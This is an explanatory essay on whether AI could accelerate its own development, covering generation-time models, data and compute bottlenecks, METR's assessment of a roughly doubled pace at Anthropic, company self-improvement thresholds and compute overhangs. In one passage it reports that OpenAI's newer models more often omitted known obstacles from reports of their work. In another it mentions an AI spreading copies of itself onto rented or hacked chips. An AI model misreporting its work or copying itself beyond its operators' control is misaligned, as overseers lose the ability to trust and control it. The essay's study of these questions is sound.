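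Ord shows that growth faster than exponential but never infinite becomes the normal kind when AI systems arrive in generations. In equations without a delay between generations, such growth is a narrow special case. For example, if A starts at 1 and each generation adds A² to it, the values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. Under the same rule without the delay, A would reach infinity in the time one generation takes. The delay keeps A finite on every date, because each generation adds a finite amount and only a limited number of generations fit into a year.

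A vertical asymptote requires the rounds to shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. If the first round takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, all the rounds together take 24 months. If the rounds instead take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months (12 divided by the number of the round), they still shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. The size of each improvement matters little. If the rounds shorten fast enough, even adding 1 to A every round produces an asymptote, whereas slower shortening rules one out for any finite improvement per round.

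Generation time, which is how long each new system takes to build, is easy to confuse with doubling time, which is how long efficiency takes to double. In the accelerating case worked out earlier, the tenth doubling takes 3.4 months. If each new system takes six months to build and all the gains arrive with it, efficiency can only keep up that pace if some systems deliver more than one doubling at once.

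Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops in AI development vary in length. It takes decades to replace the main technology for making advanced chips, months to improve pretraining, and seconds to improve a scaffold, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. The fastest loops affect only a small part of the system. An AI that repeatedly rewrote its own scaffold would probably soon run out of improvements if the model inside stayed the same. AI might shorten every loop by a large factor, but each probably has a minimum length.

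If each round of self-improvement multiplies capability by a constant factor, Ord expects progress to speed up as the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, he expects capability to grow at a fast but steady percentage rate and eventually level off. It might level off because AI has reached the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, possibly well short of the highest intelligence physically possible.

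A minimum generation time is only mildly comforting. If each three-month round made AI ten times more capable, the gain over a year would be 10,000x. Ord adds that AI could be dangerous without changing the shape of the curve, since a steady tenfold speedup would bring a decade of progress every year. His result is useful in practice because it identifies a quantity that companies could measure. He suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times for pretraining and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

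He also cautions that r measured over a few years is only limited evidence that an explosion is under way if it is above 1, or that one isn't if it is below 1, because whether growth reaches a vertical asymptote depends on the whole future course of the loop.

### Long training runs

Training is probably the most important of these delays at present. Chan and colleagues report that a training run can take three months or more, however quickly AI researchers come up with ideas for it. Developers could reduce this delay by continuing to improve the same model through post-training instead of starting again, or by training more efficiently. Eth and Davidson argue that experiments and training runs could keep getting shorter as the loop went on, because better algorithms have historically made both more efficient.

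If a company halves the compute needed for training, it can either produce an equally good model in half the time or spend the same three months on a better one. Competition may favour the second choice, which leaves the generation time unchanged.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would delay an explosion. In its spreadsheet model, retraining makes an explosion take about three times as long if the initial training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. Except under very extreme assumptions, the explosion takes more than 10 months with a 100-day initial run and more than 7 months with a 30-day one. A separate theoretical analysis in the same note predicts a smaller delay because it assumes that training runs will already have become very short before the explosion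 begins. A government watching for an explosion would therefore want to know how long training runs were when it started.

### Data and feedback from the real world

The supply of training text won't grow as fast as the number of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues say that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that better software, by definition, achieves the same capability with less compute and less data, and that researchers can reuse the same data in each experiment.

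Data quality is a harder problem. Companies now pay experts to demonstrate their work for AI to copy. Once AI is better than those experts, it can no longer improve by copying people. It would have to make better examples than any that exist, either by spending longer on each one or by setting itself problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Forethought thinks this is possible but slower.

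Each major discovery would also make some of a self-improving AI's training obsolete. Current models understand the transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it, but no such material would exist for a technique an AI had just invented. The AI could write a paper about it, but current models learn poorly from a few examples, so it would have to generate a large, varied set of material and use compute to train on it. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax", and thinks that AI which matches human researchers on familiar methods may do worse than them on methods it has just invented.

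Forethought concludes that both problems would slow the loop but not stop it from accelerating, because they would delay every stage by about the same proportion. If a company's successive models would otherwise take 12, 10 and 8 months, and poor data adds 50% to each, they take 18, 15 and 12 months, so progress still speeds up. But if the delay grows from 50% to 100% and then 150%, they take 18, 20 and 20 months, and the acceleration disappears. The delay could grow if work becomes harder to check the further it exceeds human ability. Forethought's confidence depends on this not happening, and no one has trained models on such data over many generations.

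Outside computing, feedback is often slow and expensive. An AI can test a change to a training program in a data centre, while a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. Forethought expects AI researchers to get round this by inventing a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. It points out that the same algorithm mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on one game is little use at the other. This is reasonable, but it depends on the loop having already produced the new algorithm. Slow feedback in biology would delay the effects on medicine and much of the economy, but it wouldn't stop AI from improving AI.

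### Research judgement

Work that AI can't do could limit how much AI research speeds up. If people still had to do a tenth of the research at their usual speed, and no other work could replace it, research as a whole could never go more than ten times as fast. If they had to do a hundredth, the limit would be 100 times.

The work left to humans would probably include choosing which questions to pursue. Forethought accepts that there is far less data on good research judgement than on programming, and that skills learned through reinforcement learning still don't transfer very well. Companies might have to record their researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job. That could delay the start of an explosion, but this limit would disappear once AI could do the whole job.

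Judgement may not be the last part of research to be automated. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems can sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed. Yet GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can finish in hours or days. Chan and colleagues say there is no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress, and METR's analysis of bottlenecks at Anthropic isn't public.

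The remaining human share probably wouldn't stay constant. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models it as shrinking whenever AI improves, but never reaching zero. The speed limit set by human work then keeps rising, and it may or may not rise faster than AI approaches it. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't show whether that limit or the human one would take effect first.

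### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, the creator of the deep learning library Keras, argued in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that no human brain, working alone, can design an intelligence greater than its own. He noted that none of the billions of people who have lived has done so (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018).

The record is accurate but is weak evidence. Almost none of those billions of people were trying, and nobody working alone has designed and built an airliner either. A company that automated its research would run many copies of an AI with access to published research and large data centres. Together, the copies would resemble a large, well-equipped institution, and institutions regularly build things that no individual could.

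Chollet might partly agree, because he thinks most human intelligence lies outside the brain. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes Chollet's summary of his argument, which is that general intelligence does not exist, human intelligence is largely stored in civilisation, and the environment currently limits it. One argument against general intelligence is that no mind could do well if every possible set of data were equally likely. A commenter on *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum discussion of Chollet's essay, replies that the physical universe has regularities, so an AI would only need to outperform people in this universe.

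Chollet's point about the environment is much stronger. A brilliant researcher with no laboratory may discover less than an average one with a good laboratory, and more brilliance won't necessarily help. In AI research the laboratory consists mostly of chips, so this is an early version of the compute objection. But the comparison with people works less well in AI research. A more intelligent chemist still has to wait for the same reaction, whereas an AI that finds a better algorithm may be able to run more experiments on the same chips.

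## Evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI development

For most of 2026, public evidence of how much AI was speeding up AI companies' research came mainly from the companies themselves. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR, an outside organization, found that progress had roughly doubled in speed and concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

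METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to extracts quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency, and its training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves). They also saw staff surveys and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously. They interviewed about 15 key employees, but not about particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers, who METR believes know more than anyone else at the company about measuring the speedup, helped collect and analyse the data.

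METR estimates that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. Most of METR's team now holds this view, though some disagreement remains, according to METR's summary, which is reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

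The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Part of this speedup is visible only in models that Anthropic hasn't released. The system card (the safety document published with a model) for its Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7x. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR says METR's own figure is higher because it includes newer internal models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent internal models, known only as Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out the view that there was one sudden jump, with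 a model called Mythos, and no other change in the rate of progress. He says someone looking only at public models could argue for that view.

Estimates that depend heavily on one new model can vary widely. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses Anthropic's earlier estimates for Mythos Preview, which ranged from 1.86x to 4.28x. The highest figure implied that 8.6 months of ordinary progress had happened in about two months. METR's 1.9x is close to the bottom of that range, but it covers a full year and several models, so it is less likely to reflect one unusually good release.

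METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI. If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then without AI its pace would now be about 1.2 times what it was before. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting them, rather than by working fully autonomously, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, he said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

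### Why METR rules out faster growth in training compute

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup in Anthropic's progress. Steady compute growth already contributed to the earlier pace of progress, so continued growth at the same rate would not cause an acceleration.

In the earlier example, training compute grows 5x a year and efficiency grows 3x, so effective compute grows 15x. Suppose Anthropic's index works like the scale built by Ho and colleagues, on which capability rises with the logarithm of compute. For the index to rise twice as fast, effective compute would have to grow 15x twice in a year, or 225x. If efficiency still grew only 3x, training compute would have to grow 75x. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute in many areas, and a change close to that size would be hard to miss.

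Ruling out compute as the cause of the speedup makes the finding more surprising. If half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from software, as Forethought assumed for AI in general, and the contribution from compute stayed the same, the pace of software progress must have tripled for the overall pace to double. A threefold speedup is within Forethought's range of 2x to 32x for the initial speedup after full automation, even though people still run the research at Anthropic. This could mean that AI assistance is more powerful than many researchers expected, or that the index exaggerates the improvement.

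METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration either, because they thought diminishing returns and dependence on compute would normally prevent one unless some other input grew remarkably fast. AI labour could be that input, but there are other candidates. METR's statement covers training compute, not the compute Anthropic uses for experiments or for running AI agents. A company that buys more chips to run agents may describe the resulting progress as "due to AI", even though it also depends on the extra chips. METR warns that it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI.

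### How far to trust the estimate

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, so readers can judge the published trend in benchmark scores but little of what convinced METR. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the unpublished case is stronger. That may be right, but METR says in its summary that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. An outside expert who saw all the evidence might therefore be less certain than the headline suggests.

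Anthropic refused a small number of METR's requests for data, and METR described its flow of information as relatively narrow. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. Those models have a large effect on the result, so an error in how Anthropic tested them could change it substantially.

The tests mostly have clear answers. If Salvaggio is right that models improve most on tasks like these, scores may rise faster than the ability to do open-ended research. METR lists this as a reason it might be overestimating the acceleration. But it also saw evidence that the index had sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects, so the index could be biased in either direction.

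The estimate also depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and Lorica reports a range from 1.1x to 2.9x. At 1.1x, there would be almost no speedup to explain. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 excludes 1.1x, presumably because it reflects only the uncertainty within one method.

When METR included models from other laboratories, the estimate fell to 1.4x. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which could explain the difference by making the company's later acceleration look larger. If the overall pace rose only 1.4x and compute still contributed half of the old pace, software progress would have sped up by 1.8x instead of 3x. That would still be a substantial change, but easier to explain without a powerful feedback loop.

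Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. The 12-fold figure is the most dramatic in the assessment but deserves the least weight. Both figures came partly from informal Slack polls. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because one person's productivity isn't the same as the speed of a whole company.

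Even if reports of a 12x productivity gain were accurate, AI research as a whole could have sped up much less. If labour supplied a third of Anthropic's research input, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, and every researcher became 12 times as productive while research compute stayed the same, total research input would rise by a factor of 12^(1/3), or about 2.3. This is close to METR's estimate but doesn't confirm it, because the 12x figure is too unreliable.

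METR could also be underestimating the acceleration. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and automating more research tasks could push them higher. Overall, a real acceleration at Anthropic seems likely, and AI probably contributed substantially to it, but the specific figures of 2x and 80% are much less certain.

### No bottleneck in sight, with low confidence

METR considered algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, and data, and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it said it wasn't confident in its current view.

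The absence of a barrier to progress is weaker evidence of acceleration than it may sound, because a company can keep making progress at a constant pace. If a shortage of experimental compute held Anthropic at twice its old pace for the next year, its models would keep improving quickly, but the feedback loop would have stopped accelerating.

The 12-month period also ends before some of the obstacles researchers expect, such as the shortage of internet text that Chan and colleagues foresee after 2028.

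### What the earlier evidence suggested

Several researchers had tried to measure the effect of AI on AI research before METR published its November findings. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* fitted different curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem in steps before answering. A new training approach can therefore speed up progress even if AI does none of the research, which is one reason to be cautious about attributing a steeper curve to AI speeding up its own development.

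In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR agreed, because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research by itself in key areas. But METR thought the evidence in the report didn't adequately support the conclusion. It objected to a staff survey that had a small sample and answer options that weren't detailed enough. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative answer.

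METR's main objection in May was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. Six months later, METR reported roughly that situation at Anthropic. A company that looks only for AI that can replace its researchers could miss the point at which AI makes them much faster. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also points out that the February report relied heavily on evidence outsiders couldn't see, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

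In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the speedup using the amount of code Anthropic produced. The company had reported that its staff were merging (adding to the shared program) eight times as much finished code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic assumptions, Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output.

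This assumes that a line of the new code is worth as much as a line written before 2025. If AI writes longer programs to do the same job, eight times as much code represents less than eight times as much work. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. If labour supplies a third of research input, doubling every researcher's output would raise the total by only about 26%, much less than the acceleration METR later found.

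Another July study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), tested whether AI could complete a whole research project. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In these "shadow evaluations", the researchers who had worked on each question judged the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers. A further run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results.

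Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and newer models might do better. But the results are consistent with what Anthropic's staff later told METR. An agent that can do all the engineering may save a researcher weeks of work, even if it can't yet write a paper that experts would accept. AI could therefore speed up research considerably before it can do research alone.

Also in July, METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback loop was probably not yet self-sustaining, but they didn't have METR's November data. A doubling of Anthropic's pace would be a reason to repeat their calculation, but it wouldn't by itself overturn their conclusion, because they were estimating the strength of the loop rather than the current speed of progress.

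In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, with people still supervising the work. Anthropic rated the work with its own models, which could have overestimated Claude's contribution. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027. Todd considers nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

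The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work will be about as easy to hand over as the first quarter was. Companies are likely to automate the easiest work first, so the share could rise more slowly later. The index also measures Claude's share of the work rather than the speedup. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the remaining 74% at their old speed, the project would go about 1.35 times as fast. The speedup could be larger if Claude also helped people with their share, but the index doesn't directly measure that help.

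### Naam's objection

The writer Ramez Naam made the most detailed sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), published on 27 September, shortly before METR's assessment. He accepted that AI already helps to improve AI and expected progress to remain extremely fast, but estimated that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

Naam also argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration and that companies needed exponentially more resources to keep up the same pace. METR's findings weaken the second claim, because they suggest that Anthropic has accelerated without faster growth in training compute. But they don't show runaway acceleration or directly measure the strength of the loop. Naam had said that he could be wrong and that better data was needed.

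In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses workplace data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks make AI look much more capable than it is in real research. He measures the length of a task by how long it would take a person. Inside OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts predicted, and according to Naam, the gap is widening.

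Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company hadn't published anything as detailed. His findings and METR's therefore mostly concern different companies and different kinds of work, so both could be accurate. Anthropic may be ahead of the others, or its benchmark scores may be rising faster than its models' usefulness in research. The second would be a serious problem for METR's estimate. Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing data on real tasks, as OpenAI has.

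### Why a doubled pace doesn't show that r is above 1

A company can double its pace of AI development even if r, the returns to software research, is below 1. This is because a new tool can give research a one-off boost that fades as ideas get harder to find.

Two hypothetical companies used to double their software's efficiency every 12 months. Both adopt AI researchers and immediately make progress twice as fast, so their next doubling takes six months. After that, their feedback loops follow the two earlier worked cases, with r above 1 at one company and below 1 at the other.

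| Doubling after AI arrives | Time taken if r = 1.5 | Time taken if r = 0.67 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 2nd | 5.2 months | 6.9 months |
| 3rd | 4.5 months | 7.9 months |
| 4th | 4.0 months | 9.1 months |
| 5th | 3.4 months | 10.4 months |
| 6th | 3.0 months | 12.0 months |

An observer couldn't tell the companies apart during the first six months. The second company progresses faster than before for more than three years, but is back to its old pace by its sixth doubling. A 2x speedup might therefore appear at the start of either path.

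METR's headline comparison has the same limitation. It compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average since, so it can show that the pace has changed but not whether it is still rising. METR's evidence that some growth rates have recently increased further is more relevant, but the public can't examine it in detail. Some of the speedup may also come from staff learning to use existing AI tools, a gain the company can make only once.

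The other inputs at Anthropic have also changed. Training compute can contribute to progress without growing faster than before, and the company may have hired more researchers or used more compute for experiments. To estimate r, researchers would have to separate the effects of these inputs from those of better software, then check whether further software gains kept raising the pace of progress.

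The doubling provides some evidence about compute bottlenecks. In the pessimistic version of Whitfill and Wu's estimate, extra researchers achieve nothing without more near-frontier experiments. If METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, this version looks less plausible, unless the number of those experiments also grew much faster than before. METR's statement about training compute doesn't show whether it did.

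Repeated measurements would help more than a single comparison, and METR may be well placed to make them. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Under this arrangement, which is separate from the November assessment, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR has no access to Anthropic's model architecture, which could make it harder to work out whether better designs are driving the progress.

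### Company thresholds

AI companies have also set their own thresholds for the risks of AI that speeds up AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whose colleagues carried out the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Mowshowitz says this is her own reading of the assessment and the policy. Anthropic could disagree, given METR's range of 1.3x to 3x.

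On 5 November, McCandlish promised an analysis from Anthropic in "the coming weeks". It is supposed to explain where the company stands relative to the policy and describe new safety and security measures. To give a clear answer, Anthropic would need to state which measure of progress it uses, because METR's estimate ranged from almost no acceleration to almost a tripling depending on the method.

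OpenAI reported on 17 November that one of its released models had reached a self-improvement threshold for the first time. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the "High" threshold and GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the same ratings. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers both new models, has a section on the tests used to assess "High" self-improvement capability.

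The rating measures what Astra can do, not how much faster OpenAI's research has become. A capable model might save little time if staff had to check everything it did. OpenAI found that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. A researcher unaware of those obstacles might build the next experiment on a faulty result and lose some of the time the model had saved.

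### Revised forecasts

METR's findings soon affected forecasts. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research, was written by forecasters who now think a superhuman AI researcher will most likely arrive in 2027. They pushed their dates back during 2025 but later moved them earlier, mainly because of METR's assessment, according to Way Into AI. By November 2026, each forecaster's date for when AI would outperform top human experts fell between September 2027 and September 2028.

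Other observers disagreed about how surprising the assessment was. Mowshowitz says that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, so an estimate of 2x was a large change. Mowshowitz revised his own views only slightly. Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier, and he thought people should have taken the companies' statements more seriously.

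*AI 2027* changed its dates mainly in response to METR, so the new dates aren't independent evidence that the loop is strong. If the true speedup was nearer 1.4x, or came largely from a one-off gain, the case for the earlier dates would be weaker. On the other hand, Naam, who is sceptical of a rapid takeoff, acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. The revision seems a reasonable response to new information, but a forecast for 2027 still depends on the speedup continuing to grow.

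## How spare computing power could turn a software advance into a sudden jump

A compute overhang could still cause a jump in capability even if the speedup at Anthropic faded. How large and sudden the jump would be depends on the kind of overhang, and people often use the term for different situations.

### Three meanings of one term

The forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* recommends that researchers avoid the term or define it whenever they use it. Its writer asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got several answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The writer considers this definition useless because, with good enough methods, very little hardware would be enough. One commenter disagreed, saying it matters a great deal whether researchers are a few easy discoveries away from building human-level AI with much less compute than the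 largest training runs use.

In a running overhang, enough chips exist to run many copies of a powerful AI as soon as somebody has the software. AI Impacts defined "overhang" in this sense, which a commenter on its blog says has become less common but still describes something important. A single training run could produce a model with a capability nobody had before, and anyone with the model's weights could then run many copies of it.

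In a training overhang, developers could quickly make their largest training runs much larger. *Taboo "compute overhang"* suggests this as the best standard definition of "compute overhang", if people insist on one.

The glossary of the discussion site LessWrong defines an algorithmic overhang as a situation in which a new method could get far more out of existing chips.

| Kind of overhang | What is stored | What releases it | Rough time needed | What it yields |
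| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running | Chips that could run many copies | A capable new model, or a cheaper way to run one | Hours to weeks | More copies |
| Training | Chips and money not yet used for the largest training run | A decision to spend more, or the end of a restriction such as a pause | Months | A larger model |
| Algorithmic | Waste in present methods | A discovery | Days if it makes an existing model cheaper to run, months if it requires a new one | More copies, a better model or both |

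A training overhang takes months to release because a company has to gather the chips and wait for the run to finish, but the gain could still be large. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, ten times as much training compute adds about 0.39, as much as they attribute to 16 months of better methods.

An algorithmic overhang could be much bigger, but the historical example on LessWrong doesn't show that the gains would arrive suddenly. A council of advisers to the US president reported in 2010 that computers had become 43 million times faster at a standard production-planning problem between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. The old algorithms were therefore very inefficient, but the algorithmic gains averaged only about 2x a year over those 15 years.

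A commenter on *Taboo "compute overhang"* also separates the overhang before human-level AI from the one that remains after it. The first human-level system will probably use its compute inefficiently. The remaining overhang is the difference between the intelligence its makers got from that compute and what the AI could get from the same amount after improving its own software a few times. Recursive self-improvement is one way to use this second overhang, as would happen in a software intelligence explosion.

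### How many copies the chips could run

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations over 100 days. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so its chips perform about 5.8 × 10^19 operations per second. When training ends, the company can use the same chips to run the model. If one copy needs 10^14 operations per second to work at human speed, the chips can run

5.8 × 10^19 ÷ 10^14 ≈ 580,000 copies.

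If an engineer then finds a way to run each copy on a tenth of the compute, the number of copies rises to 5.8 million. The number is so large because training a model takes far more compute than running a copy of it. This training run used as much compute as one copy would use in about 158,000 years of work.

The figure of 10^14 comes from *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that roughly matches people across intellectual work.) Byrnes estimates that the brain has about 10^14 connections between cells and that each carries 0.1 to 1 signals per second. Counting one operation per signal gives 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second. He thinks an AI might need perhaps a hundredth of that, because a program can use the brain's methods without simulating its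 cells, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers without simulating a pocket calculator. He admits he doesn't justify the factor of 100.

Others expect a copy to need much more. A commenter on *Counting AGIs*, a post that estimates how many AI workers would exist at first, spent a few months on the question and estimated about 10^15. In early 2023, the median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 for what a copy will need five years after somebody first demonstrates human-level AI.

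| Operations per second for one copy | Copies on the training chips | Copies after a tenfold efficiency gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^14 (Byrnes) | 580,000 | 5.8 million |
| 10^15 (commenter) | 58,000 | 580,000 |
| 3 × 10^17 (Metaculus) | 190 | 1,900 |

With the Metaculus figure, the company gets the equivalent of a small department instead of a large city.

devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, avoids brains and starts from a real language model. Meta trained a version of Llama 3 on about 24,000 H100 chips. One H100 can produce about 2,000 tokens (pieces of text) per second with that model, and devrandom allows each copy 40 per second. The training chips could therefore run 24,000 × 2,000 ÷ 40, or 1.2 million copies. The result is close to 580,000 mostly by coincidence, since the two calculations concern very different systems.

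Llama 3 is far from human-level, so devrandom has to assume that a much better model would have a similar ratio of training compute to running compute. A commenter on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* offers some support for this. A model ten times larger takes ten times as much compute to train on the same data and ten times as much to run, so the compute used for training could still run the same number of copies. Developers usually train larger models on more data as well, which raises the ratio and the number of copies.

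The assumption fails if developers first reach human-level AI by using a lot of computing power to run it. A commenter on *Counting AGIs* expects the first transformative system to need every available technique, possibly including millions of copies working together. In that case, the copies would together count as one system, and the company would have no spare chips to run a second.

Dividing one rate by another also leaves out memory. According to a passage that Byrnes quotes, a leading chip in 2022 could perform about 10^15 simple operations per second but fetch only about 10^12 bytes per second from memory, so it could spend much of its time waiting for data. Each copy also needs memory for its own work in progress. If the company's chips had enough memory for only 800,000 copies, a tenfold cut in arithmetic would raise the number from 580,000 to 800,000. To reach 5.8 million, the new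 method would have to save memory too.

The total also depends on how fully the chips are used. The training rate of 5.8 × 10^19 counts operations the chips actually performed, and they might perform only half as many when running copies, which would cut the total to 290,000. devrandom's estimate is less exposed to this problem because it starts from the number of tokens a chip produces. Neither calculation accounts for other demands on the chips. A company that has just finished training a successful model will want to use them to serve paying users or train the next model, and running copies for its own research would leave fewer chips for either.

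But the AI could also run on chips other than the ones that trained it. Byrnes argued in the comments on *Counting AGIs* that a company whose AI could do any remote job would outbid every other customer for rented chips, and that thieves or the AI itself might spread copies further. Another commenter replied that cloud companies have already promised much of their capacity to others, and that customers would need time to start buying the AI's work. These contracts would probably slow the spread by months or more if the company obeyed the law, but they wouldn't stop a stolen model from running on hacked machines.

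### What a million copies could do

devrandom expects a million human-level copies to amount to a "collective superintelligence", Bostrom's term for a system whose power comes from many minds working together. Because the copies have identical weights, anything one of them learns through further training can be copied to all the others. People have to teach each other slowly, by talking and writing.

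A commenter doubted that intelligence adds up in this way, and asked whether a hundred thousand copies of GPT-4 would be as smart as GPT-7. Evidence in 2024 suggested they wouldn't be, since combining many answers from one model improved the result only a little. The commenter expected AI copies to resemble a human organisation, which does much more work than one person but isn't much smarter. Copies of one model also tend to share the same blind spots.

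The copies might not easily learn from one another either. Training a model on a new task often makes it worse at old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A company therefore can't just combine what a million copies have learned in different jobs. One reply is that developers already combine updates from thousands of chips when they train one model. The copies could send their hardest cases to a central cluster, which would keep training a single model and send the changes back. This seems workable, but it produces a million generalists. If the company wants specialists, their weights will differ and it loses part of the advantage.

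Extra copies also help little when each step of a task depends on the one before, as in a long proof. Faster copies would help more. devrandom gives the example of the GroqChip, a specialised processor that can run one copy of a model the size of Llama 3 at 300 tokens per second, more than seven times the speed assumed above.

Many copies would still matter for work that divides into separate pieces with easily checked results, such as searching millions of programs for security flaws. The number of copies alone might matter less, since the world already has more than eight billion people. devrandom replies that most people are busy keeping civilisation running, while the copies could all work on AI research. The company might prefer to rent them out, and chips that run AI researchers can't run those researchers' experiments at the same time. But even a few thousand copies could outnumber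 the research staff of an AI company. If they soon found a way to run themselves on less computing power, as one commenter expects within a week, the running overhang would let them start exploiting an algorithmic one.

### A brain-like method that needs little compute

The calculations so far assume that human-level AI needs a very large training run. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI that needs hardly any compute by present standards. If he is right, an enormous algorithmic overhang already exists.

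Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its outer layer, the cortex, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he thinks it runs more or less a single general learning method. The instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after the human and chimpanzee lines split. Yet humans went on to invent farming, science and computers with the same brain design. No researcher knows how the cortex works, so at least one powerful learning method remains undiscovered. Byrnes believes this method has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack.

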